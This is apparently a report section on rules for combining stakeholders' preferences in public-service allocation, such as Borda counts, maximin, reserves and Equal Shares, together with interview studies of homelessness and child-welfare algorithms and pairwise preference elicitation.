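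The theorem applies when an agency is choosing among three or more policies and has only rankings of them. With two policies, a majority vote satisfies all the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not apply to an agency that averages weights, because weights contain more information than rankings. But averaging them assumes that different groups' numbers are comparable.

Circles also can't arise when the policies lie along a spectrum and every group likes a policy less the further it is from the group's favourite in either direction. The example fits this pattern, with policies running from A, which favours exits, through C to B, which favours the most vulnerable. Head to head, A and C each beat B by 3 to 1 and tie with each other. The agency still has to choose between A and C, but that is a much smaller problem than a circle.

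### Protecting the least satisfied group

Maximin picks the policy whose lowest score from any group is highest. A's lowest score is 4.3, B's is 4.4 and C's is 6, so C wins. Like averaging, maximin needs scores that can be compared between groups. It can override the other groups' preferences for a tiny gain in the lowest score. For example, a fourth policy that scored 9 with three groups and 5.9 with the other would still lose to C.

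Maximin also treats the group that likes an option least as the "worst off". Providers like A least, so maximin rejects A to protect salaried staff, who are not the people in most need. An agency that wants to protect the neediest clients has to write that into the objective or a constraint.

Nash bargaining is one compromise between averaging and maximin. It multiplies the groups' gains over what each would get if talks failed, so a very low gain for one group pulls the product down. If that fallback is zero for every group, the products are about 871 for A, 826 for B and 1,296 for C.

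*A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) compared several such rules on loan decisions involving a bank, an applicant and a regulator. Rules that followed only predictions or a single stakeholder did well on narrow measures such as accuracy, but the compromise rules did better across a broader set of measures that included fairness. The researchers wrote the stakeholders' preferences themselves and assumed honest answers, so the comparison is better evidence about the rules than about real banks and borrowers.

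The software then picks the rule with the best weighted score across the measures, using weights the user supplies. Setting the weights is still a value judgement, so a user who cares mostly about accuracy will get one rule and a user who cares mostly about equal treatment may get another.

### Turning one group's demand into a constraint

The agency can let one group set the objective and another set a condition, instead of blending their views. Suppose policymakers choose the policy, but providers can insist on a minimum score for service to the most vulnerable. With a minimum of 3, policymakers choose A. A minimum above 3 and up to 6 excludes A, so they choose C. A minimum above 6 leaves only B, the policy they like least.

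The constraint guarantees the group that sets it a minimum score, however much worse the other groups fare. It doesn't require comparing scores between groups, but it gives that group's demand absolute priority up to the threshold and no weight beyond it. Two constraints can also be impossible to meet together. For example, no policy qualifies if providers insist on a score of at least 7 for the most vulnerable and current clients insist on at least 5 for waits.

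Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024) used a constraint of this kind in a study of child protection investigators, who decide whether a child should enter foster care. Some investigators judge certain cases better than others do, so the researchers looked for a better way to assign cases that left no investigator worse off than under the existing rotation. They cite concerns about burnout and turnover as a reason for protecting staff. In simulations, the new assignment cut unnecessary foster care placements by up to 14% and reduced missed maltreatment cases.

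A constraint therefore need not worsen the overall result much. But it treats the present arrangement as an entitlement, which is easier to defend when it protects an investigator's workload than when, say, it lets a provider keep receiving the easiest clients.

### Reserving shares for different principles

All these methods choose a single policy for all units. If there are many units to hand out, the agency can instead divide them into shares and allocate each share by a different principle. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez developed this approach for medical rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

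Many hospitals' emergency plans relied on a priority point system, in which one formula ranks all patients for all ventilators. In *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) describe how this forced an all-or-nothing choice about whether to give frontline health workers priority. Michigan did, but New York did not because they might then take most or all of the ventilators. Pathak, Persad and colleagues recount that a task force on ventilators had faced the same difficulty and found it unacceptable that no ventilators might be left for other people, including children.

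Aziz and Brandl (2021) explain in *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* that a reserve system divides the units into categories, each with its own priority ranking of the patients. For example, health workers might come first for a fifth of the ventilators, while the rest go to patients by medical need. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, attribute much of the criticism of priority systems to their use of a single priority order. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the team persuaded officials and medical ethicists to adopt reserves for vaccines and therapies.

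The order in which an agency fills the categories matters as much as their size. Suppose it has ten homes. Four are reserved for people with serious illnesses, and the other six go to whoever has waited longest. Every second person in the queue is seriously ill, starting with the first.

- If the agency fills the open homes first, three go to ill people and three to others. The four reserved homes then go to the next four ill people, who end up with seven homes out of ten.
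- If it fills the reserved homes first, they go to the four ill people who have waited longest. Of the next six people in the queue, only one is ill, so ill people end up with five homes.

They would also have got five with no reserve. Pathak and colleagues stress the importance of processing order, and MIT News gives an equivalent example in which health workers get more ventilators if hospitals hand out the general supply first. An agency could therefore announce a 40% reserve that changes nothing, perhaps without realising it. People who qualify for several categories add a further complication, which *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026) examines for school choice in Chile.

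A reserve guarantees a share of the resource to each chosen principle, but doesn't protect principles without a share. In the running example, the agency could allocate half its homes under A and half under B. If the scores average out, the mixture gets 6.5 for exits, 6 for the most vulnerable and 3.5 for waits. Policymakers would score it at 6.05, slightly above C, but current clients would score it at 4.6, because neither half makes waits predictable. Reserves also need a resource that comes in many units. A provider with one vacancy a year could only alternate between principles.

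The Method of Equal Shares, a rule for spending public money, divides the budget equally among voters as virtual money and funds a project only if its supporters' shares can cover the cost. A group with a fifth of the voters therefore controls a fifth of the money, even if the majority dislikes its projects.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) adapts the Method of Equal Shares for a committee of 38 residents who distributed arts funding in Winterthur, Switzerland. Individual members received half the virtual money. Small groups of members spent the other half on eight shared aims, such as support for newcomers. The committee funded 43 of 121 projects. If it had ranked the projects and funded them from the top until the money ran out, it would have funded 35 using only the individual votes, or 33 using only the groups' points. Total spending would have been almost the same, but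 both rankings would have favoured larger projects.

### Strategic answers and the tyranny of the majority

The Winterthur comparison is weakened because members knew which rule would apply, and some voted with that rule in mind. One ignored projects that seemed to have no chance, and another withheld votes from projects that the groups had already backed heavily. They might have voted differently under another rule.

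It is hard to stop people from misstating their preferences to get a better result. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and three or more options can win, then either one voter always decides the result or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. A rule that uses chance can avoid both problems.

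The tie under Borda gives three of the groups a reason to submit a false ranking. If policymakers move C from second place to last, C loses a point and A wins by 5 to 4. Former clients can also move C to last, and current clients can do the same to A. If all three groups do this while providers answer honestly, B wins with 5 points to A's 4 and C's 3, even though those three groups like B least.

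Averaging instead gives groups a reason to exaggerate their priorities. If policymakers claim to care only about exits, their score for A rises from 6.7 to 9 and its average rises from 5.525 to 6.1, so A beats C. If all four groups put their whole weight on the criterion they care about most, A still wins, by 6.25 to 6. An agency should expect some exaggeration wherever a group knows the rule and has homes or contracts at stake, since Los Angeles policymakers already suspect that people inflate their triage answers.

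Averaging can also underrepresent a minority when everyone is honest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population with a majority and a minority, each of which agrees internally. They treated each group's weights as an arrow and calculated how often the averaged arrow produces the minority's preferred result when the two groups disagree. The minority gets its way in a smaller share of these cases than its share of the population, and that share shrinks as the groups' views diverge. By their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputed cases if the two groups' arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% if the angle is 150 degrees, which means the groups want nearly opposite things.

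In housing, the shortfall may be closer to the first figure. Two groups' arrows can be more than 90 degrees apart only if one group counts something against a policy that the other counts in its favour, but disputes about spare units are usually about how much weight to give things that both groups consider good. The calculation also assumes that cases vary equally in all directions, and real applicants don't.

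Strategic answers make things far worse for the minority. Feffer and colleagues show that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average exactly to its own true view. Sometimes the two sides never settle, because each has a reason to change its answer after seeing the other's. Whenever they do settle, the majority wins every disputed case, so averaging, which looks like a compromise, produces a tyranny of the majority. This result depends on people being free to report any weights, including negative ones. A form that accepts only weights between 0 and 1 limits the exaggeration, but enough may remain to change the winner, as it did with the policymakers in the example.

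Using the median weight instead of the average makes exaggeration less effective. But with two internally united groups, the median is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Alternatively, the agency could draw one participant at random and use that person's weights. Nobody would then gain by lying, and a minority of 30% would have a 30% chance of having its weights chosen. If the agency in the example drew one of its four groups, A would win with probability one half, and B and C with probability one quarter each. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. It would also be hard to justify to people in shelters why a random draw had set the county's housing policy for years.

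The researchers recommend discussion alongside any formula. Discussion can reveal an easy way to meet a group's demand, such as telling people their place in the queue, which none of the three policies includes. If people still disagree afterwards, they still need a rule for combining their views.

### Why group weights are a policy decision

So far each of the four groups has counted equally. Suppose the agency breaks the Borda tie by counting current clients twice, because they have the most at stake. This adds 2 points to C and 1 to A, so C wins by 7 to 6. If the agency instead counts policymakers twice, because voters elected them, A gets 2 more points and C gets 1, so A wins by 7 to 6. The groups' views are the same in both cases, so the agency's choice of weights determines which policy wins.

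Giving each group an equal vote is also a choice, and so is how the groups are defined. Clients have two of the four votes only because the agency treats current and former clients as separate groups. If it merged them and averaged their weights, the combined group would rank the policies C, A, B. Borda would then give C 4 points, A 3 and B 2, while plurality would produce a three-way tie. A consultant who lists the stakeholder groups for a workshop may therefore influence the result more than any participant.

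Some rules are less sensitive to this than others. Maximin's result does not depend on how much each group counts, although adding or removing a group can change it. Under averaging, policymakers would have to count nearly four times as much as each of the other groups before A overtook C. An agency can check this before it commits itself, and publish how much the weights would have to change to produce a different winner. If a small change is enough, as with Borda here, the consultation has not settled the matter, and an accountable body should make the decision openly.

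Participants can also set the weights. In Winterthur, members voted on how to split the money between individual votes and shared aims. Their preferred share for the aims ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so the organisers split the budget equally. Yang and Scheurer found that 30 of the 32 members who answered a later survey were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their chance to take part. But the members had equal votes, and all were residents giving away a foundation's money. In housing, someone would first have to decide how much each group's vote counts.

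### When one of the views comes from an algorithm

Foster care agencies may want to combine a professional's judgement with a prediction. In most US counties, caseworkers look for homes one at a time, and whoever starts first gets first choice. Highsmith (2024), in *Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care*, proposes a mechanism that uses two rankings for every child. The caseworker ranks the available homes, and an algorithm ranks the same homes by the predicted chance that the placement will last until the child leaves foster care for good, for example by returning to their family or being adopted.

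The mechanism searches for placements that satisfy a condition called unanimity. If a caseworker ranks three homes 1, 2, 3 from best to worst and the algorithm ranks them 3, 1, 2, both rankings put home 1 above home 2. Placing the child in home 2 is therefore open to a joint objection. Homes 1 and 3 are not, because moving the child from either one to any other home would be worse in at least one ranking. The mechanism treats homes 1 and 3 as equally good and aims to place the child in one of them. A matching of all the children is unanimous if no other matching could free more children from joint objections without creating one for another child or leaving a placed child without a home.

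As far as supply allows, this method avoids placements that both the caseworker and the algorithm rank below the same alternative. If one of them is badly wrong, the other's ranking offers some protection. Caseworkers may also be more willing to use a system that takes their views into account. Highsmith cites a survey in Pennsylvania in which only 32% of caseworkers thought the state's existing tool was good at recommending the most suitable families.

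Unanimity doesn't settle real disagreements, however. If the two rankings are exact opposites, no joint objection to any home is possible, so the condition excludes nothing. It can even lead to a matching in which all the caseworkers would be happier if they swapped homes. Highsmith therefore adds a second stage that makes these swaps when they create no new joint objection. The children don't submit rankings, so their wishes count only if their caseworkers pass them on.

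In a simulation, the average predicted chance that a placement would last was 7.8 percentage points higher under the basic mechanism than when caseworkers chose in turn. The second stage added another 0.6 points. But the simulated caseworkers simply matched children with foster parents of the same race, which worked barely better than random choices. The mechanism would have less room to improve on the choices of skilled caseworkers.

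Under this mechanism, a caseworker can also gain by submitting a false ranking. Suppose two children need placements, and both have the rankings above. One gets home 1 and the other gets home 3, which the second child's caseworker likes least. That caseworker can claim that only home 2 is acceptable and get it, although the algorithm ranks it last. This is riskier when there are no more homes than children, as is usual in foster care, because the child may end up with no placement. Highsmith also extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result to this setting. Under fairly mild conditions, every sensible way of merging the two rankings, other than copying one of them, sometimes lets either the caseworkers or the agency gain by distorting their input without making anyone else on that side worse off.

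## What interviews and workshops show each group wants

Researchers have asked policymakers, workers, clients and parents what they want from public-service matching systems, mostly in interviews and workshops with 12 to 35 people per study. Policymakers in Los Angeles discussed a proposed algorithm that would maximise exits from homelessness, whereas workers and clients in the two most detailed studies discussed one already in use elsewhere, which predicts who will come to harm. Some of the apparent disagreement between groups may come from the difference between the two systems.

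### Policymakers in Los Angeles

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who influence LAHSA's rules on who gets housing. Ten had advisory roles and three represented leading providers. Four had worked as matchers or caseworkers, and only two had ever been homeless.

Each interview took 60 to 75 minutes over Zoom. The interviewer, a specialist in AI, asked what was wrong with the current system and then showed slides describing four possible goals for a system: fewer days on the street, homes for the people most likely to die there, the largest number of people off the streets, or fewer emergency-room visits and less jail time. The interviewer warned that the choice of goal can affect fairness. For example, if people likely to die on the street get priority, homes will probably go to those with serious diagnoses, and non-White people are less likely to be diagnosed.

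The interviewer then showed the algorithm's estimated results and left out most of the mathematics. Charts compared past matching with two versions of the algorithm, one that enforced allocation parity by race and one that enforced outcome parity. According to the slides, clients could know their place in the queue and their estimated wait.

Before the slides, ten of the 13 policymakers had mixed feelings about using AI for matching, two were positive and one was negative. Afterwards, five were positive, seven were mixed and one was still negative. Five people became more favourable according to the paper's table of answers (four according to its text), and nobody became less favourable. But two of the researchers had helped to design the algorithm, and the slides showed its likely gains without the assumptions behind them. The answers are better evidence that these policymakers would consider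 such a tool than that they would adopt it.

Several policymakers welcomed the gains in equity but disagreed about which kind of parity to require. One felt better about allocation parity, because past decisions may have favoured some groups and a model that learns from them could repeat the pattern. Both versions learn from the same records, but the worry still has some merit because anyone can check equal shares by counting who got a home, whereas a promise of equal outcomes depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates. Another policymaker objected to allocation parity because not everyone needs permanent supportive housing. The paper does not report how many took each side. The slides listed the same gain in exits for both versions, so choosing between them did not require giving up any of that gain.

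Policymakers also disagreed about telling clients their place in the queue, and some had mixed feelings themselves. One would have loved to do it but couldn't see how the present system would allow it. Another thought it somewhat dangerous but admitted that they would want the same information if they were homeless. Someone compared the queue to the one at a deli counter but added that housing was "much higher stakes than a sandwich".

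They were cautious for practical reasons. A client whose expected date slips may stop trusting staff, and one who hears that the wait is ten years may give up on the government altogether. A client who expects a home soon may stop seeing a mental health worker. These are guesses about how clients would behave, and most of the people making them had never been homeless. They are also stronger reasons not to announce a date than not to announce a place in the queue, because an agency knows who is ahead but has to forecast when homes will come free.

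Many participants distrusted the data. Policymakers called the client database "horrible" and "really crappy", and said some caseworkers don't update files. A file may record that a client has a disability but not which one, so a man with a prosthetic leg looks the same as a man with schizophrenia. One person worried that clients of agencies with poor records would lose out under any algorithm. Another pointed out that Hispanic people receive street outreach at a lower rate than they experience homelessness, so the records underrepresent them. Staff also mark clients as housed but rarely find out whether the placement worked, so no model can reliably learn which placements last.

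Much of what the policymakers wanted had little to do with prediction. Clients can turn a unit down, a 19-year-old will probably need to move on, and a shared shelter can remind someone of jail. Four people suggested a tool to help caseworkers find out which housing a client qualifies for, and one of them also wanted it to flag missing forms. One policymaker recalled that when a politician called about a particular client, staff had to comply regardless of the client's score. An algorithm wouldn't stop such calls, but a published queue would make the exceptions easier to spot.

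Ten of the 13 wanted people to stay involved in matching and to treat the algorithm as one more thing to consult. The person who remained opposed thought a computer would break a human connection. One of the ten, however, warned that because caseworkers decide quickly and under stress, they can come to treat a suggestion as a rule. How much the algorithm would achieve if matchers could overrule it remains unknown.

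### What caseworkers do with a score they disbelieve

Some of the Los Angeles policymakers regarded inflated triage answers as bad data, but caseworkers can see them differently. In 2019 Naveena Karusala and colleagues published interviews with policymakers and providers about a triage questionnaire of this kind. According to a summary of the findings in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), the score did not necessarily guide the match. When it differed from a caseworker's own view of a client's vulnerability, the caseworker sometimes reassessed the client to justify a particular service.

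The caseworker sees the second assessment as correcting the tool's mistake, but a policymaker who needs to compare thousands of clients sees it as making the scores less comparable, because only some clients have a caseworker willing to reassess them. Both may want the most vulnerable people to come first and still disagree about whose judgement should identify them. Any algorithm trained on the records will also learn from caseworkers' opinions recorded as questionnaire answers.

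### Workers and providers under a system in use

The fullest evidence from workers and clients concerns a tool that replaced such a questionnaire. When staff press a button, the software pulls a person's records from the county's data warehouse and predicts the chance of three things over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, a mental health hospital stay funded by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and a booking into jail. The resulting score, from 1 to 10, determines the person's position on the waiting lists. The researchers gave the tool a pseudonym, but the county reports they cite come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

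Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, explained this system through comic strips because many homeless people have difficulty reading. They met individually with four county workers, five non-profit providers and 12 current or former clients, in sessions averaging 108 minutes. Each of the eight strips introduced one stage of the design, such as choosing what to predict or which data to use, and left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. Participants gave their answer before the researchers shared some other participants' answers and, finally, what the county had actually done.

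Two local providers later helped design a second study and became co-authors. They collected 45 cases in which people thought the tool had harmed someone. *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the cases into seven kinds of failure and turns each into a short comic. In one, a character called Charlie declines mental health care after bad experiences with institutions and so gets a low score. Eight workers and providers, 11 people with experience of homelessness and three policy advocates discussed the cards, almost all in workshops with others from their own group. Every card shows a failure, so the discussions can't be used to estimate how often the tool fails, but they are more informative about what people do when it does.

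Workers' main complaint was that the tool predicts the wrong things. County workers in the study by Kuo and colleagues said that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. One worker described someone who went every week, then stopped, and turned out to have moved into a tent. That person's health was probably worse than before, yet in a model that counts visits it would appear to have improved. A provider objected that measures such as hospital stays capture costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. Another said that a young woman newly on the street would score close to zero, although she was in far more danger than someone with years of experience there.

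Workers also felt powerless to correct the results. A county worker said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". The county has an alternative assessment for cases where the score looks wrong, but the worker said staff were "really not supposed to" use it. The worker had to file a special request for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three.

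Providers remembered having more influence over the old questionnaire. They could discuss adding questions to it at least once a year, but these discussions stopped when the algorithm was introduced. One county worker doubted that members of the public could say anything useful about the tool, as opposed to the housing programmes. The detailed objections in both studies are good evidence against that view.

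Workers asked for authority to overrule the score and thorough training in when to do so. They also wanted to add written accounts of a person's situation to the numbers, because a count of hospital stays doesn't show who is in danger from whom. One worker proposed counting visits from street doctors the same way as hospital visits, because many homeless people avoid hospitals and the street doctors already keep notes. But workers in the earlier study said that street clinics often keep no records the system could use, so someone would have to check whether usable records exist before adopting the idea.

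In the meantime, workers find ways around the tool. Tang, Zhi and colleagues heard from one who asks about domestic violence gradually, because many people say no to a direct question and only later realise that what they went through was abuse. Others bring scores they doubt to regular case conferences, where workers discuss clients. A small group wrote its own assessment to support appeals to the county. These efforts help some clients, but they also make a place on the list depend partly on having a persistent worker.

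A high priority score doesn't guarantee a good match either. Some people with the highest score went into programmes with little support, because those had more vacancies, and a county worker said some of them had traumatic experiences there. Another worker warned that housing someone alone can raise the risk of a fatal overdose, since neighbours on the street may have been keeping an eye on them. Workers therefore wanted a plan for each person after the move, which the score doesn't cover.

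### Toronto's alternative to a risk score

Canadian federal rules, like HUD's, require communities to assess clients in a standard way. Toronto does this without a predictive risk score. The city developed its approach with Indigenous organisations, frontline staff and people who had been homeless, and avoided the VI-SPDAT because it can be biased. Moon and colleagues spent three months there, interviewing 31 staff and watching 21 staff at work for about 60 hours, at a call centre, on street outreach and in shelters. Workers ask some questions when a client arrives and add to the answers as they get to know each other, to find out what support the client needs.

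Privacy came up in the Toronto observations, though it hardly did in Los Angeles. A Toronto shelter can't see what other shelters have written about a client, and one worker valued this because it gives clients a fresh start. Staff also record what clients tell them. When a visibly weak man who had come straight from hospital said he had no medical problems, the workers wrote that down and let him go to bed, expecting a housing worker to raise the subject again later.

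This respect for clients has drawbacks. Because shelters can't share files, clients answer the same questions repeatedly, often while hoping for a bed that doesn't exist. One worker described a frustrated White client who, when asked his race, said he was Black. Staff record such answers too, so the database can list one person under several races. Any parity requirement by race depends on that field, so an agency's equality rule may conflict with its promise to respect what clients say.

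Most workers were comfortable with how the city collects and shares information, and support for the approach was strong. But building trust takes time, and shelters with more staff have more time for it. The researchers interviewed no clients, even though the approach is meant to respect them, and the study did not test whether Toronto houses people better than cities that use scores.

### Current and former clients

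In the Pennsylvania studies, 23 participants were or had been homeless. Kuo and colleagues spoke to five people who were homeless at the time and seven who no longer were. Neither they nor the failure-card researchers compared the answers of currently and formerly homeless participants, so the studies don't show whether people who have lived through a placement want something different from those still waiting for one.

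Most participants accepted that vulnerable people should come first if there had to be an order, but they disputed the county's idea of vulnerability. A former client said the tool seemed to favour people who cause problems for others over people who suffer inwardly. He had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times. A woman said her cancer had gone undiagnosed because doctors assumed she was after opioids. People with such experiences may stay away from hospitals, and others can't afford the bill. The tool then counts fewer visits for both groups, however ill they are.

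Outdated or missing records caused a different problem. One woman had first become homeless as a former foster child without family, and now faced losing her home again because she was ill and couldn't work. She rang the county to update her file but reached nobody. A man who had come from another county had no local records at all. These clients wanted a way to correct or complete their information. That is a more modest demand than changing the objective, and an agency could meet it under almost any rule.

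Several clients wanted the tool to ignore race. A currently homeless participant who identified as African American said that everybody has their own battles. A provider disagreed, asking how a system could be equitable without considering the discrimination that Black people face. A client who favours a race-blind system may still be unhappy with how its results differ by race, but the researchers did not ask anyone about that trade-off.

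Clients also had doubts about questionnaires. One who had got in through a questionnaire said, "I'm a really good test taker." Clients wanted more human involvement, and some suspected that the county would use the score as an excuse not to look into people's lives properly. Several thought the county could use its data better by telling people about every service they qualify for, housing or not.

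After seeing how the score worked, the woman whose file was out of date planned to send in new medical documents to improve her chances. Openness of this kind would give the county more accurate information, but it also gives an advantage to people who happen to learn how the system works. Los Angeles agencies withhold some information from clients partly to stop them gaming the process, but her example shows that secrecy can also hurt clients who only want to correct their records.

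### People who reject ranking or prediction

Some clients objected to the whole exercise. One homeless participant asked what more they had to say to prove they were important enough to live somewhere. Others wanted the county to build more housing or help people as soon as they lost their homes. In the failure-card workshops, one participant called for more shelters, hospitals and staff, and another thought the tool ignored unemployment, which he saw as the real cause of homelessness. A policy advocate said people should ask whether an algorithm improves a process instead of assuming it does.

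Researchers have asked people what they want most directly in child welfare, where some US agencies use models to predict which families may harm a child. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, most of them caseworkers or parents whom an agency had investigated. They explained how the models work, then asked what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, what the models' advantages and drawbacks were, and how workers should behave. In a final exercise, each person wrote at least four ideas for change, with or without technology.

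Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought made existing problems in child welfare worse. They proposed low-tech and no-tech alternatives that they believed would better address the underlying problems. Some still suggested using data to evaluate agencies and their staff, to advise teachers and other professionals when *not* to report a family, or to direct help to parents before any harm occurs.

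Surveys before and after the workshops showed little change in participants' opinions, so the discussion probably didn't create the opposition. Recruitment may have contributed, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts and through an organisation for affected parents that also trains advocates. They also heard from few people who had been in foster care, and children could not take part.

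A smaller study found some support for prediction under certain conditions. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers while they explored a model's predictions on screen. They were asked about three ideas of fairness for characteristics such as race: the model should not use the characteristic, it should label equal shares of each group as high-risk, or it should be equally accurate for each group. This third idea, called equalised odds, requires the model to flag the same share of truly high-risk cases in each group and wrongly flag the same share of the rest.

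Suppose 20 of 100 families in one group are high-risk, and 40 of 100 in another. A model catches three-quarters of the high-risk families in both groups and wrongly flags a tenth of the others. It flags 15 + 8 = 23 families in the first group and 30 + 6 = 36 in the second, so it flags a larger share of the second group even though its error rates are the same for both.

Participants slightly preferred equal accuracy, but when they compared individual cases, they agreed little about who should get the same treatment. People who agree on a principle may therefore still disagree about whom it applies to. Equal accuracy also differs from both kinds of parity on the Los Angeles slides, so policymakers there might have chosen differently if they had seen more options.

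The child welfare findings carry over to housing only in part, because people have more reason to reject a prediction that an agency may use against them. A high score in child welfare can lead to an investigation of a family, whereas a high score in Allegheny County's housing system can help someone get a home. But both groups complain that a model built on official records mostly reflects people whom officials have already dealt with.

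An agency needs to find out what people object to. A better score won't satisfy someone who thinks everyone has a right to a home; only more housing will. Someone who accepts a queue but distrusts prediction might accept Toronto's approach, which still gives certain groups priority. A worker who dislikes counting emergency-room visits may accept a model that predicts something else.

### The groups side by side

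The table covers homeless services only. "Not asked" means that none of these studies put the matter to the group.

| Design property | Policymakers | Frontline workers and providers | Current and former clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many exits as possible | Many hoped AI would make the process more efficient | Not asked; one provider would judge success by stable housing and satisfying work | Not asked |
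| Most vulnerable first | Doubted that current data identify them | Broadly agreed, but wanted a different measure | Broadly agreed, though some rejected any ranking |
| Racial equality | Split between allocation and outcome parity | Not asked about parity; one provider wanted race taken into account | Not asked about parity; several wanted race ignored |
| Known place in the queue | Divided, with worries about trust and motivation | Not asked | Not asked |
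| A person can overrule the system | Ten of 13 wanted people involved | Strongly wanted, with training | Wanted more human involvement |
| Better information about clients | Distrusted the records | Wanted written accounts and, in one case, street doctors' notes | Wanted to update their files |
| Suitable housing and later support | Wanted client choice and a suitable unit | Wanted a plan for each person | Some wanted help to continue after the move |
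| More homes instead of ranking | Not asked | Asked, but the objections quoted come from clients | Some put this first |

Every group wanted human control and distrusted the records, in two places and about two different systems, so these views are more than a reaction to one badly designed tool. But the groups may mean different people when they ask for human control. A policymaker is likely to think of a matcher who sees the whole list, a worker of someone who knows the client, and a client of someone who will listen. One approach is to use software to inform a discussion. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* describes a committee that used a purpose-built interface to explore data in its weekly discussions (2025).

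The empty places in the table also show what researchers have not asked each group. Researchers have asked only policymakers about telling clients their place in the queue, although clients have the most to gain from knowing it. Clients in Pennsylvania could criticise a score for measuring the wrong thing, but nobody showed them a rule that maximises exits and might leave a very vulnerable person waiting.

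### How far the answers can guide a design

Interviews are good for learning people's reasons, and a reason can matter even if only one person gives it. A worker who explains that people visit emergency rooms to keep warm has identified a possible flaw in the model, and an analyst can then check whether visits rise on cold nights. A survey with fixed answers would probably have missed this, because its designers wouldn't have known to ask. Interviews also let people say that the county should build homes instead, which they can't do when asked only to choose between two queue rules.

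Interviews and workshops can't establish how common a view is. If one client in ten held some opinion, a random sample of 12 clients would miss it 28% of the time. These samples weren't random. A supervisor passed the invitation to county workers, and workers, providers and churches helped recruit clients, so people who avoid all of them had little chance of taking part. As a provider told Kuo and colleagues, "You should be worried about who's not in the waiting room." Small numbers matter less for the Los Angeles policymakers, because few people hold that kind of influence.

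The materials participants saw may also have shaped their answers. Policymakers saw charts of an algorithm's gains and mostly warmed to it, while clients and workers in the failure-card study saw seven ways a tool had gone wrong. Swapping the materials might have narrowed the gap between the groups. The two Pennsylvania housing studies and the two on child welfare also share an author, Haiyi Zhu of Carnegie Mellon University, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

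Finally, people in an interview can ask for several things without choosing between them. A client may want the most vulnerable people to come first and also want a reliable waiting time, although each urgent newcomer makes everyone else wait longer. A policymaker may favour equal outcomes by race when shown a slide in which equality does not reduce the number of exits. To set a weight or a constraint, an agency has to know how many exits people would give up for equality, or how many extra weeks they would wait so that someone in greater danger could go first, but participants in these studies were not asked either question.

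## Experiments that turn choices into weights, and how stable the answers are

Researchers use pairwise comparisons to find out how many exits from homelessness a person would give up to help the most vulnerable. The person sees two policies, each better in some respect, and picks one. Most people can do this, although hardly anyone can say directly that exits deserve a weight of 0.7. Each choice limits what the person's weights can be.

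### From choices to weights

Suppose policy X gets 70% of people out of homelessness and serves 40% of the most vulnerable, while policy Y gets 60% out and serves 60% of the most vulnerable. Assume that a person scores each policy by the weighted sum of its two results. If the weight on exits is *w*, the weight on serving the most vulnerable is 1 − *w*. Someone who chooses X reveals that

70*w* + 40(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 60(1 − *w*)

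X is 10 points ahead on exits and 20 points behind on service to the most vulnerable, so this simplifies to 10*w* > 20(1 − *w*), which means *w* is above 2/3. For this person, a percentage point of exits matters more than twice as much as a percentage point of service to the most vulnerable.

The same person then chooses a policy with 70% on both measures over one with 80% exits and 30% of the most vulnerable served. They give up 10 points of exits to gain 40 points on the other measure, so 40(1 − *w*) > 10*w*, and *w* is below 0.8. Together, the two answers place *w* between 0.67 and 0.8.

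A good third question would offer two policies that someone with a weight in the middle of that range would rate equally. One policy could offer 74% exits and 50% of the most vulnerable served, and the other 70% and 61%. The two tie at a weight of 11/15 (about 0.73), so either answer halves the range. Ten questions of this kind would narrow a single weight from anywhere between 0 and 1 to a range about 0.001 wide. Each extra criterion adds another unknown weight, so it requires more questions.

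People don't always choose consistently, so many researchers treat a choice as evidence about the weights instead of a strict limit on them. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person is equally likely to choose either of two options with the same score. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring option rises to 73% when the gap between the scores is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Software then searches for the weights that make the person's choices most probable.

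Freedman and colleagues applied this approach to kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Several sets of swaps may allow the same number of transplants, so the software needs a way to break ties. The researchers asked members of the public which of two patients should get a kidney, estimated how much weight they gave to patients' characteristics, and used those weights to break ties.

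### Choosing among candidate housing policies

Officials at LAHSA told Vayanos, Ye and colleagues that they had repeatedly struggled to work out what policymakers value. The researchers designed a set of questions to find out and tested it on housing data (*Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, 2020).

They used the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 Continuums of Care to build 25 candidate policies. Each policy is a short decision tree that applies up to three yes-or-no tests to a client's record, then sets the client's chances of getting permanent supportive housing, rapid re-housing or services only. To make the policies differ, the software drew random weights and searched for the tree that did best under them without exceeding the available housing.

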